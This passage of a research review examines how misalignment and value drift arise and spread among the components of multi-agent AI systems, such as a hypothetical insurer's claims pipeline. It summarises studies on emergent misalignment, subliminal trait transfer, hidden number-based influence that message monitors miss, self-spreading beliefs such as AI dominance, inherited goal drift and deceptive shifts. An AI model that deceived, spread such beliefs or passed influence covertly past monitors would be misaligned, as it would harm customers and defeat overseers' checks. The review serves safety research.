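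| Model and training data | Harmfulness before | After fine-tuning | After fine-tuning with SafeMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, dialogue summaries | 0 | 62.0 | 5.0 |
| OLMoE, database queries | 0 | 64.0 | 17.0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, dialogue summaries | 0 | 70.0 | 1.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b, harmful examples only | 2.0 | 84.0 | 7.0 |
| Qwen3-30B, harmful examples only | 1.0 | 67.0 | 4.0 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE, harmful examples only | 2.0 | 83.0 | 2.0 |
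| Llama 4 Scout, harmful examples only | 7.0 | 79.0 | 3.0 |
| Mixtral 8x22B, harmful examples only | 7.0 | 78.0 | 8.0 |

Most of these runs trained only a small add-on to each model. When Kim and colleagues let training change all of OLMoE's weights, including those inside the experts, the penalty still cut the score from 58.0 to 2.0. They conclude that routing plays the central role. But the penalty may protect more than the routing. A router's choices depend on the model's internal activity, so keeping those choices the same in every layer probably keeps much of that activity the same too.

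### Repair or detour

Routing can also make a model look safer than it is. In *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) retrained all of OLMoE's weights to refuse disguised harmful requests. The original model gave harmless answers to 47%, 10% and 24% of requests under three kinds of disguise. After retraining, it did so for 99% or 100%.

They then had the retrained model process the same requests using the original model's routing, and the share of harmless answers fell to between 54% and 61%. Retraining had repaired some of the faulty experts' behaviour, but a large part of the improvement came from the router sending the requests to other experts.

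The paper's method, RASA, finds faulty experts by comparing pairs of requests with the same harmful aim, one that the model refuses and one that gets through. It flags the experts that run much more often for requests that get through and retrains only those, keeping the router frozen. It then freezes the experts and trains the router to treat a disguised request like a plain one. When the original routing was restored, models trained this way still gave harmless answers 94% to 96% of the time.

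Liang and colleagues in effect ran version swap tests inside a single model. In one test, they took a model that RASA had repaired and restored the old weights of only the suspect experts. Harmless answers fell from 100% to 31%. When they did the same to an equal number of randomly chosen experts, harmless answers fell only to 92%. In the opposite test, they moved the repaired experts into the original model, and harmless answers rose from 10% to 74%. An outside customer could not run these tests because they require access to the weights.

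Kim and colleagues use "safety-critical experts" to mean the experts that keep the model safe, and in their account fine-tuning does damage by routing requests away from them. Liang and colleagues use the term in nearly the opposite sense, for the experts that produce the harm, so retraining that routes requests away from these experts hides the damage.

Together, the results imply that a model's safety depends on both its experts and its router. A refusal requires an expert that produces one and a router that sends the request to that expert. The amount of routing drift is therefore a poor measure of danger on its own. More drift went with more harm in the experiments by Kim and colleagues, but in those by Liang and colleagues, retraining the whole model moved the routing five to nine times as far as RASA did while making the answers much safer.

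Keeping the routing fixed also preserves any faults on the original routes. When Liang and colleagues tested SafeMoE against disguised requests, the share of harmless answers from OLMoE rose only from 47% to 53%, from 10% to 18%, and from 24% to 30%. Kim and colleagues had designed SafeMoE for a different purpose, to stop fine-tuning from making a safe model worse.

An insurer could run into both problems in sequence. Suppose the supplier of the assessor's base model made it safe largely by routing requests around the faulty experts. The insurer then fine-tunes the model on past claims, the routing drifts as it did under ordinary training in the first paper, and some requests reach the faulty experts again. This sequence is inferred from the two sets of results, but it would explain how an assessor could lose safeguards that had passed every test the year before.

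The detour also makes the model refuse more harmless questions, which customers would notice. Retraining all of a Qwen model's weights raised its refusal rate on sensitive but harmless questions from 5% to between 50% and 97%. With RASA, the rate was 9% to 24%.

It is less clear which layers of a model to examine. Kim and colleagues found the largest drift in OLMoE's upper layers, and penalising drift in the upper half alone worked about as well as penalising it in every layer. Liang and colleagues found 86% to 96% of their suspect experts in the lowest four of OLMoE's 16 layers. Their selection method may exaggerate this concentration, because the average difference between the paired requests was similar in all layers, and those experts were selected because variation was greater in the lowest ones.

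### Narrow training with broad effects

Most composite systems consist of separate models, and their owners often fine-tune one to specialise in something. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) showed in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* that such training can greatly change a model's behaviour outside its specialty. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws but did not mention them. They then asked it eight questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. The fine-tuned model gave harmful answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. Some of these answers said that AI should enslave humans. The rate for fine-tuned GPT-4.1 was about 50%. Betley and colleagues call this emergent misalignment.

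Three comparisons helped narrow down the cause. The effect did not appear in models trained on secure code, or in models trained on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did comply, but they did not become broadly hostile, whereas the insecure-code models still refused most explicitly harmful requests. Betley and colleagues suggest that models generalize the intent implied by the examples more than the examples' content.

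In the claims system, an assessor trained on past decisions that quietly cheated customers might learn more than strictness about claims, and checking that it still refuses openly harmful requests would not reveal the change. But a few bad decisions in the archive would probably not be enough to cause this. Betley and colleagues report a follow-up study in which the effect appeared only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure, and a little further training on good examples greatly reduced it. Most of the datasets in this research are also at least partly synthetic, so the effect of training on an insurer's real records is less certain.

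The size of the effect depends on which questions are asked. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* notes that the 20% figure comes from eight selected questions, and that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found the effect broad but uneven across questions. A model's internal activity on a question before the narrow training partly predicted how badly it would answer that question afterwards.

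*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) offers an explanation for why narrow fine-tuning can cause broad misalignment. It identifies a small set of directions in a model's internal activity that existed before any fine-tuning and that training on each of four unrelated kinds of bad data drew on. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced rates of up to 45.4%. On this account, narrow training strengthens a character that the model could already adopt, so two specialists with different base models could respond quite differently to the same training.

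Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found exactly that. They trained eight open models on the same thirteen narrow datasets with the same settings, and tested each for eight kinds of bad behaviour outside the subject of its training. If a model showed a behaviour at rate $r$ before training and $r'$ after, its shift was

$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

This is the share of the remaining room for deterioration that the training used up. A model that went from 20% to 60% would have a shift of 0.5. The table gives averages over the thirteen datasets for five of the models:

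| Model | Shift across all behaviours | Shift in deception | Shift in sycophancy (flattering or agreeing too readily) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.438 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.127 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.005 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.011 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 |

If an insurer's assessor ran on Ministral and its customer-facing agent ran on Qwen3.8, training both on the same flawed data would change the assessor greatly but the customer-facing agent very little. This difference between the models is the most direct evidence that identical training can produce uneven drift. Matched training on good answers to the same questions caused almost no shift, so the change came from the content of the bad answers.

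The extreme results, from Ministral and Qwen3.8, are less certain than the general spread. Ministral's scores on tests of ability also fell by 6.7 percentage points, so some of its wrong answers may reflect lost competence. Qwen3.8 has an unusual design, and the training method applied to only part of the model, so it may be less resistant than it looks. Each combination of model and dataset had only one training run.

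Domingues and colleagues also found no clear relation between size and the amount of shift in their eight models, and the two newest models shifted least. Betley and colleagues' claim that more capable models are affected more was true within OpenAI's range, but these results suggest it may not hold more generally.

An overall score can hide differences between components. Domingues and colleagues also gave every trained model the eight questions that Betley and colleagues had used. Among pairs of models with identical scores on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours, most often deception. If two such models were components of one system, their value divergence measured by the single score would be zero, even though one might deceive customers while the other discriminated against some of them.

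### Traits that pass between related models

Emergent misalignment affects the component being trained. It can spread to other components if they are trained on that component's output, which is a common way to build a smaller or cheaper model. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) found in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* that traits can pass this way even when the output is unrelated to those traits. They call this subliminal learning.

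In their simplest experiment, the researchers instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded any output that wasn't plain numbers in the right format, then fine-tuned a "student" copy of the original model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning. Students trained on numbers from a teacher without the owl instruction showed no such change.

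Misalignment passed from teacher to student in the same way. Cloud and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code to produce a misaligned teacher, then removed 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its output. The student still gave misaligned answers about 10% of the time, roughly ten times the rate of the comparison models. In a more realistic version, the teacher wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only those that were correct and showed no sign of ill intent. About 8% of that student's answers to neutral questions were misaligned, compared with less than 1% for the comparison models.

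Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this, and a simplified version is short. Suppose the teacher and student start with identical weights, and the teacher's training moves its weights by a small amount $\Delta_T$. On any input, even an unrelated one, the teacher's output changes by about $J\Delta_T$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the output responds to each weight. If the student takes one small step, of size $\eta$, towards matching that output under a squared-error loss, its own weights move by

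$$\Delta_S = \eta J^\top J \Delta_T, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta_T \cdot \Delta_S = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta_T\rVert^2 \ge 0$$

The student therefore never moves against the teacher's change, and almost always moves partly in the same direction. This argument requires the student and teacher to start from the same weights. Otherwise the student has its own $J$, and imitating the teacher may not move it in a matching direction.

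The experiments fit this pattern, since students built on a different model from their teacher mostly did not pick up the preference. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 did pass preferences to each other, but outside reports suggest that they share a starting point. Fine-tuning was also necessary, as a model that only read the numbers in its prompt did not acquire the preference. Other researchers have since looked for hidden influence between agents in conversation.

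Later studies show that a common base model is not strictly required. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used families of small open models that differ in known ways. They counted the training runs in which the student's preference ended up higher than in every comparison run:

| Relation between teacher and student | Runs above every comparison run | Median gain in those runs, in percentage points |
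|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different model families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer between less closely related models is usually slight, but one run with different starting weights and data order produced a gain of 61 points. Transfer can also be stronger in one direction, because some models pass on preferences well but acquire them poorly. An insurer therefore couldn't assume that its orchestrator and assessor would influence each other equally.

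The gap remains wide with larger models. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model told to love cats wrote a million number sequences, and a Qwen student and a Llama student trained on them under the same settings. The Qwen student then named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, and the Llama student in a few percent, up from zero. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports a similar contrast for a skill. A Qwen student became much better at counting letters after training on a Qwen teacher's answers to unrelated instructions. A Nemotron student scored 9.5%, no better than before, even though direct training on letter counting could raise its score to 80.9%.

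Suppose the insurer fine-tunes both the assessor and the customer-facing agent on thousands of practice claims written by its orchestrator, which has a slight, unnoticed bias towards refusing claims. If only the assessor shares the orchestrator's base model, it will probably acquire most of this bias and the customer-facing agent very little, even though both learned from the same carefully checked data. If all the components shared one base model, their values would stay more similar, but the monitor might acquire the same bias as the agents it is supposed to check.

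The insurer may also not know which components are related. The names GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 do not show that the two models share a starting point, and suppliers rarely publish such details. Cloud and colleagues recommend that safety checks cover the origins of models and training data as well as the models' behaviour.

Researchers still disagree about the mechanism. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original weights unchanged. But Tang and colleagues also produced the effect by training all the weights of a small Pythia model. The answer matters to customers because LoRA is a common way to make specialists.

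### Merging specialists into one model

Owners can also combine specialists by doing arithmetic on their weights, which needs no further training. If $\theta_0$ is the base model and $\theta_i$ is a version fine-tuned for skill $i$, the merged model is

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_0 + \sum_i \lambda_i(\theta_i - \theta_0)$$

where $\lambda_i$ sets how much of each skill to add. The specialists stop being separate components, but their differences remain in the sum.

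Hammoud and colleagues showed in 2024 that simply merging specialist models into a safety-trained model can make it less safe. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) found in *When Skills Meet Safety* that the result depends on the base model. They added a harmless mathematics skill to several open models and tested them on a fixed set of harmful requests. Mistral, which was weakly protected to begin with, became somewhat less safe. Qwen and Llama looked slightly safer, but this was largely due to errors in the automated judging. When the researchers varied the requests to get past refusals, the merged Qwen model often complied, while the merged Llama model seldom did. Much of Qwen's weakness was there before the merge, so testing only the new skill's effect on a fixed list of requests could miss it.

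Zhou and Rodolà (2026), in *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, tested whether emergent misalignment survives when models are merged. They merged a Qwen model trained on bad medical advice in equal parts with one trained on risky financial advice. The merged model kept 95% of the average broad misalignment of its two parents. When the medical model was merged with a harmless model instead, only 1% remained. The results for Llama were similar, at 92% and 0%. Merging therefore helps remove broad misalignment when only one of the models has it, but not when both do, even if they acquired it from training on different subjects.

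Merging a misaligned model with a harmless one reduces the broad misalignment more than the narrow harm that came with it. In a mix of 60% bad-medical model and 40% harmless model, 10% of the broad misalignment and 37% of the bad medical advice remained. Someone who tested that merged model with general questions might find almost nothing wrong and release it, even though it still gave dangerous answers about medicine. Similarly, an insurer's merged assistant could behave well in ordinary conversation but still cheat on the one type of claim that the misaligned model had been trained on.

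A merge can also lose useful abilities that depend on joint training. Zhou and Rodolà tested models that read another model's internal activity and answer questions about it, a possible basis for a monitor. One such model, trained on two tasks together, recovered 23.7% of the secret words that other models had learned to conceal. No merge of two models trained on the tasks separately exceeded 12.6%. If an insurer built its monitor by merging specialists, the monitor might still do well on the tasks the specialists were trained on but be much worse at finding what another component was hiding.

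Merging makes it harder to find the source of a problem, because the merged model has no separate assessor or customer-facing agent to swap. But an owner who has kept the base model and every specialist can rebuild the merged model, each time leaving out one component or reverting it to an earlier version, and run the same probe set on each rebuild.

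## Experiments that disturb one agent and trace the effect on the others

The linear influence model requires one number for each agent, its susceptibility. Researchers can estimate it by changing what an agent reads by a known amount and measuring how far its answers move. In most of the experiments below, they made the change by prompting one agent to hold an unusual view. In the others, the change arose during the experiment, when a trading agent gave way under pressure or groups of agents settled on a shared name.

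### Measuring susceptibility

The most detailed measurements come from *ValueFlow* (Liu, Liu and Shen, 2026), which builds on the Schwartz Value Survey, a psychological questionnaire covering 56 human values, such as equality, wealth and national security. Language models wrote ten yes-or-no questions for each value. A "yes" endorses the value in seven of them and rejects it in three. A judge model scores each answer from 0 (a firm no) to 10 (a firm yes). *ValueFlow* flips the scores for the three reversed questions, then averages all ten to get the agent's score on that value.

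The judge is fairly reliable. On 224 answers, its scores differed from human annotators' scores by 0.8 points on average. The questions are less reliable, since annotators agreed with the intended direction of only 87% of a sample. For example, "Do you feel the need to control others?" is listed as reversed, although a yes seems to endorse social power rather than reject it. Such mistakes probably distort susceptibility less than they distort the scores, because the same sign applies to both the answers an agent reads and the answer it gives.

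In the main test, an agent reads the answers of five other agents to a question and then gives its own updated answer. Some of the five have prompts telling them to embrace or reject the value strongly. By varying this pressure, the researchers obtain a series of pairs, each consisting of the average score $\bar{x}_i$ of the answers the agent read and the score $y_i$ of its own answers. They then fit a straight line:

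$$y_i = \beta\bar{x}_i + c + \epsilon_i$$

Here $c$ is a constant, $\epsilon_i$ is the remaining error, and the slope $\beta$ is the agent's susceptibility, which applies to the average of what the agent reads. If one of five peers shifts by 5 points, the average moves by 1 point, and an agent with a susceptibility of 0.6 moves by 0.6 points.

The table shows each model's susceptibility, averaged over the 56 values. The last column applies these figures to the earlier single-pass example, in which an assessor becomes 5 points stricter. It assumes that the orchestrator and the customer-facing agent both run on the listed model and that the linear model holds.

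| Model | Mean susceptibility | Shift in the letter to the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 0.605 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.562 | 1.6 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.452 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 0.408 | 0.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.325 | 0.5 |

The least susceptible model is just over half as susceptible as the most susceptible one, but after two steps the difference in the letter is more than threefold.

Differences among values were even larger. For Qwen3-8B, susceptibility was about 1.05 for preserving one's public image and 0.99 for detachment from worldly concerns, but 0.28 for one of the more stable values. The broad group that includes equality, honesty and helpfulness averaged 0.45, and the other three groups averaged between 0.60 and 0.62. An agent might therefore hold its position on honesty while following its peers on how much the company's image matters. A susceptibility above 1 would mean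 that the agent exaggerates what it reads, which DeGroot's averaging model rules out, but the 95% confidence interval for public image runs from 0.73 to 1.44, so the true value could be below 1.

An agent's susceptibility also depends on the test conditions. Telling an agent to give weight to others' views generally raised its susceptibility, though by very different amounts for different values. Agents also moved further when their five peers answered from the viewpoints of different countries and professions than when all five shared one viewpoint, even though the peers' average score was about the same. An agent may treat varied answers as independent evidence even if they all come from one biased source.

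Part of the effect comes from tone. Liu and colleagues repeated the test on ten values with peers that spoke confidently but had no instructions about the value. The agent's score still varied by 1.9 points during the test, compared with 6.1 points when the peers pushed the value. Confidence alone could account for about a third of the movement.

The rankings of individual values are rough. A ranking based on new questions had a correlation of 0.60 with the original. Susceptibilities measured under weak and strong pressure had a correlation of 0.55, which supports the earlier warning about predicting small shifts from large ones.

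### Where the disturbed agent sits

To measure the effect on a whole network, Liu and colleagues disturb one agent and record how far the agents that produce the final output move. They define system susceptibility as

$$SS = \frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{v \in O}\frac{\left|y_v^{\text{pert}} - y_v^{\text{base}}\right|}{\Delta_{\text{pert}}}$$

where $O$ is the set of output agents, $y_v^{\text{base}}$ and $y_v^{\text{pert}}$ are an output agent's scores without and with the disturbance, and $\Delta_{\text{pert}}$ is the size of the intended push. Suppose an agent normally scores 4 on a value and the researchers push it towards 10, a push of 6 points. If one output agent moves by 1.2 points and the other by 0.6, they have taken on 20% and 10% of the push, and the system susceptibility is 0.15.

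The researchers tested six network layouts, including a chain, a tree and a star, with every agent running on Qwen3-8B. Disturbances had more effect when they started at a central agent or at one whose messages could reach more of the output agents. They had less effect when the disturbed agent also read messages from many undisturbed peers, which diluted the disturbance. The orchestrator in the claims system is central and reads messages from many agents, so its position would help a disturbance spread while its other inputs would weaken it.

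In another test, the researchers disturbed all five agents in the first layer of a network and tracked the effect through later layers. The shift persisted for a value with a susceptibility of 0.98 and faded quickly for one with a susceptibility of 0.28. The linear model predicts this contrast, since 94% of the shift would remain after three layers in the first case and 2% in the second.

A simple formula combining susceptibility with an agent's position explained only 12% of the variation across 144 combinations of value, layout and disturbed agent. In star-shaped networks, its predictions were slightly in the wrong direction. Builders can use the general patterns when designing a system, but they can't calculate how it will respond to a disturbance using only a diagram and a table of susceptibilities.

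The average can also hide a badly affected component. Across 60 combinations, the most affected output agent shifted on average 2.4 times as far as the mean. In a quarter of the combinations, at least one output agent took on more than 30% of the push. An insurer with several customer-facing agents would need to check each one, because one could become much stricter while the average barely changed.

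Liu and colleagues recommend placing less susceptible models near the output, but in the earlier claims example such a model was better placed as the orchestrator.

### A planner, a drafter and a reviser

Survey questions are far from ordinary work, so Liu and colleagues also built a small writing team from three Qwen3-8B agents. A planner outlines an opinion piece, a drafter writes it, and a reviser polishes it without adding new claims. The topics were remote work, AI assistants in education, and what makes a meaningful career. In half of the 36 runs, the planner's prompt told it to hold one value strongly, either detachment or national security. The other two agents had ordinary prompts. GPT-5-mini then rated how strongly each text endorsed the value, on a scale from 1 to 7:

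| Value and planner's prompt | Outline | Draft | Final piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detachment, ordinary prompt | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Detachment, altered prompt | 7.00 | 7.00 | 6.89 |
| National security, ordinary prompt | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| National security, altered prompt | 7.00 | 7.00 | 7.00 |

Ratings fell by at most 0.11 points between the outline and the final piece. But the altered outlines had already reached 7, the top of the scale, so a piece could become noticeably milder and keep that score as long as it was still "very strong".

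The drafter and reviser were also doing what their roles required. The drafter had to write from the outline, and the result doesn't show that its own priorities changed. The test is more relevant to composite systems for that reason, because it shows that a whole system can depart from its goal when only one component has changed. If the orchestrator in the claims system started writing plans that stressed reasons to refuse, the customer-facing agent could produce one-sided refusal letters while passing every test of its own values.

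*ValueFlow* measures only expressed values, and its disturbances are blatant. An agent prompted to reject equality does so in nearly every answer, whereas a component that has drifted may show the change only in borderline cases. Other agents may respond differently to such occasional signs. The models tested, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o, are several generations old, and each network contained copies of only one model, while many real systems combine different models.

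Other experiments introduce the change through messages or training instead of prompts. *Corrupting Ties* (2026) edits the messages that agents exchange, so that the same biased content enters every model and layout. With prompts, two networks may differ because one disturbed agent wrote more persuasively than the other. *Alignment Propagation*, by Zheng, Hsing and colleagues, fine-tunes one agent to cooperate, aiming to make the untrained agents around it more cooperative too. A trained disposition is closer than a prompted one to what a model update would produce.

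### Taking over from an agent that has drifted

A record of past work can also influence an agent, even when no other agent is present. Suppose the supplier retires the model behind the claims system's orchestrator. The new model will read the old model's notes and half-finished cases.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested such handovers in a simulated investment fund. The agent's instructions are to maximise profit, but it keeps receiving messages that urge it to favour environmentally friendly companies. Its drift at step $t$ is

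$$GD_t = 0.5 - 0.5\left(\frac{B_{\text{goal}} - B_{\text{other}}}{B_{\text{total}}}\right)$$

where $B_{\text{goal}}$ is the money in stocks that serve the assigned goal, $B_{\text{other}}$ is the money in stocks that serve the competing one, and $B_{\text{total}}$ is the whole budget. For a fully invested fund, this is simply the share of money in the wrong stocks.

GPT-4o-mini drifted under this pressure. The newer models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B, barely drifted over 30 steps. Menon and colleagues then took a run in which GPT-4o-mini had drifted and had each newer model take over after step 30. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. The reasoning versions of Gemini and Claude usually identified the correct goal but did not fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it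 fully.

In a second experiment, the agent's instructions were to minimise emissions at first and then switch to pursuing profit. The first phase came in two lengths. After the longer one, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to zero drift within ten steps of taking over. The other models put new money into profitable stocks but did not sell the environmental stocks they had inherited. A replacement assessor could make a similar mistake by judging new claims correctly but leaving its predecessor's wrongful refusals in place.

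Some of the failures were due to the wording of the instructions. GPT-5-mini recovered consistently only when its prompt made explicit that the budget included stocks the fund already held. A standard safety test, which measures whether a model follows its system prompt when a user's message contradicts it, poorly predicted which models would inherit drift. Qwen3-235B did better on this test than the Gemini and Claude models but was among the most prone to inherit drift.

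The effect was much weaker in a hospital setting, where agents had to rank insured patients above uninsured ones while facing pressure to treat the sickest first. Only Qwen3-235B showed notable drift after taking over from GPT-4o-mini under that pressure. Menon and colleagues suggest this is because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, or because the models favour some goals over others. Resisting drift was not a good result here, since it meant continuing to put insurance before medical need.

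Every takeover in the first experiment used the same GPT-4o-mini run, so the results may depend on details of that run. Even so, they suggest that version swap tests should restore an old agent together with its memory from the same date. If an insurer restores an old assessor but leaves it reading the new one's notes, the old assessor may copy the new one's behaviour, and the test could wrongly clear the update.

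### Influence that no message mentions

In Cloud and colleagues' experiments, subliminal learning required fine-tuning. Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) found in *Thought Virus* that carefully chosen numbers in a conversation can also transmit a preference. They tried all 1,000 three-digit numbers in a model's prompt and picked those that most increased its tendency to name a particular animal.

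The researchers then built a chain of six agents running on a small Qwen model. They instructed the first to favour one of these numbers and spread its enthusiasm, and gave the others ordinary prompts. After the conversation, they asked each agent for its favourite animal. They discarded conversations that mentioned the target animal, which made up fewer than 1% of the total. All six agents named the target animal more often than before, though the increase shrank with each step away from the first agent.

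Some of this increase did not depend on which number was chosen. Conversations about random numbers also changed how often agents named the animal, so Weckbecker and colleagues compared the chosen number with random ones. Looking only at the rates before and after would overstate the hidden influence.

They also report that numbers chosen to make the first agent less truthful could make later agents less accurate on a test of common misconceptions. A monitor that reads messages for suspicious content would find none. But the link between a number and a behaviour is specific to a model, so a system built from different models should be harder to influence this way. The experiment also required someone to search for effective numbers, and it does not show that agents come across them by chance in ordinary work.

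### Ideas that ask to be passed on

In *Mind Viruses* (2026), Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues studied open persuasion by giving one agent in a six-agent coding team a belief and an instruction to spread it. They had first used another model to refine the wording over several generations. Some beliefs were harmless, such as a devotion to whales, and others were harmful, such as the idea that AI systems should dominate humans. They counted an agent as converted only if its private notes clearly advocated the belief at the end.

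The harmless beliefs spread in nearly all the models tested. The belief in AI dominance spread among agents running on Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, but not among those running on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Haiku 4.5. Some converted agents abandoned their coding tasks, though seriously harmful actions were rare. Beliefs spread much less when the first agent could reach only one teammate, which then had to convert the rest.

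A second setting was closer to a system with long-lived memory. After two agents talked, the researchers deleted their conversation, and an agent that had adopted the idea then talked to a new partner with access only to its saved files. Over as many as ten such steps, agents often kept passing on a message, but its content changed. One message about American dominance became one about the agents' dependence on their computing equipment. Probes that tested only for the original belief would have missed this change.

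How often agents passed on an idea depended on where they stored it. In related tests with ideas that called for a specific action, agents that saved the idea in their own standing instructions passed it on in 55% of meetings, compared with 17% for agents that saved it in another file. Builders can prevent agents from saving ideas in their standing instructions by not letting them edit those instructions.

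Agents with work to do were less likely to spread an idea, mostly because the work distracted them. The most effective defence was to add a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions. The warning stopped nearly all transmission, even when Papadopoulos and colleagues refined the messages to overcome it. Some warned agents persuaded their partners to drop the idea. The researchers conclude that the risk is real but currently limited. They could not get text-only messages to spread through a simulated social network, where agents were more suspicious and other posts competed for attention.

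### Conventions that nobody introduced

Agents can also converge when no one has disturbed any of them. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (Tanaka, 2026) studied a game in which agents repeatedly name the same object, with no reward for agreeing and no correct answer. In each round, one agent says a name and another remembers it. Groups of GPT-4o or Claude Haiku 4.5 agents still tended to settle on a single name.

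Tanaka's model describes each agent by a list $x$ of probabilities for the possible names. The speaker picks a name at random according to its own list, and the listener moves part of the way towards it:

$$x' = (1 - \alpha)x + \alpha y$$

where $y$ gives a probability of 1 to the name just spoken, and $\alpha$ measures how strongly one message affects the listener. Suppose two names start at 50% each and $\alpha$ is 0.2. After hearing the first name once, the listener's probability for it is 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.6. It is now more likely to say that name to someone else, and so an accident can grow into a convention. If agents could send each other their full lists of probabilities, the model would reduce to DeGroot's averaging, and a group that started at 50% would stay there.

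A slight bias changes the odds. If $h$ is the strength of a bias towards the first name, $N$ is the number of agents and each message contains $m$ names, the first name wins with a probability of about

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-mNh/\alpha}}$$

With single-name messages, $\alpha = 0.2$ and $h = 0.01$, the bias raises an undecided speaker's probability of choosing the first name from 50% to 50.25%. That name wins about 60% of the time among 8 agents and more than 99% of the time among 100. GPT-4o behaved similarly when choosing between "Dog" and "Cat". The winner varied from run to run with 8 agents but was consistently "Cat" with 800.

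In work by Flint and colleagues, described in *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026), bias outweighed chance at group sizes ranging from two agents to around ten thousand simulated ones, depending on the model and the pair of words. Interaction could also reverse the preference agents showed individually.

Chance is the greater concern for a company that runs the same small team of agents in several regional offices, because each office could settle on its own meaning of "storm damage" without any update or fault. In a very large population, a bias too small to notice could decide the outcome everywhere. A tester would need about 160,000 answers to distinguish 50.25% from an even split with reasonable confidence. However, Tanaka studied names that the agents had little reason to prefer, and chance should matter less for values on which models already have firm views.

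### Why the estimates differ

Some studies report that changes spread much more readily than Weckbecker or Papadopoulos and their colleagues found. In *The Social Cost of Intelligence* (2025), stereotypes spread to more than 80% of agents in some cases and became more than three times as strong. *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (2026) found that bias grew along chains of agents, including chains that mixed models. In one example with Gemini 3.1 Pro, one neutral-looking sentence led the first agent to favour the youngest of several candidates. Later agents treated the first agent's reasoning as confirmation, much as OpenAI's agents cited their peers when they continued a real attack.

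Results from *ValueFlow* suggest that much of the disagreement comes from method. Across 60 network tests with four values, including detachment and national security, the output agents took on an average of 10% of the push. In the writing team, which used the same model, the final pieces shifted 97% as far as the scale allowed for detachment and the full distance for national security. Agents in the networks gave their own answers after reading several other agents' answers, whereas the writing team's drafter and reviser each built on one earlier text.

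The way researchers count changes can also exaggerate small shifts or hide partial ones. *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* analyses the final agent's most probable choice, so a change in its probability from 49% to 51% can appear as a complete reversal. Papadopoulos and colleagues counted only clear advocacy, so an agent that had moved halfway towards a belief counted as unaffected.

Large differences remain when the method is held constant, so method cannot explain all of the variation. On the same test, Gemma was nearly twice as susceptible as Llama, and the same coding team spread a love of whales more readily than a belief in AI dominance. Models have been trained extensively to reject openly harmful ideas, but probably much less to reject mild preferences that sound reasonable.

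In the claims system, the shift most likely to spread would therefore be something like a habit of resolving doubts against the customer. The orchestrator would write this habit into its plans, and subagents that see only their own part of the task would carry it out. The warning that worked so well against self-spreading ideas would probably not stop it, because the plans contain no instruction to pass the habit on.

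## Experiments comparing teams with single agents and giving agents conflicting goals

Researchers who disturb one agent usually compare the disturbed system with the same system undisturbed. But a team can behave worse than a single agent running on the same model even when no component has drifted. Suppose one agent handling claims alone would refuse 2% of valid claims, the insurer's five-component system refuses 6%, and the same system refuses 9% after its assessor drifts. Dividing the work adds 4 percentage points and drift adds 3. An engineer who compared the drifted system with the single agent would attribute all 7 points to drift, but restoring the old assessor would remove only 3 of them.

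Some of the experiments below gave every agent the same goal and varied how the work was divided, and others gave agents different instructions from the start. None of them observed drift as it happened.

### Teams that are more useful and less ethical

In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compared single agents with teams whose members had different roles, exchanged messages and worked towards one goal. In the main experiments, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.1. In all 12 tasks, a business goal conflicted with ethics.

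Ten of the tasks were for a consultancy, each based on an enforcement action by a different US federal agency. In one, a bank wants to earn more from consumer loans and mentions that its most profitable customers are often poorer households and minority borrowers who refinance repeatedly or pay late fees. The agents discuss the request by email, and one of them writes the proposal. Language models then score the proposal for business value, using criteria from consulting competitions, and for ethics, using criteria from the constitution, Anthropic's published account of how its Claude models should behave.

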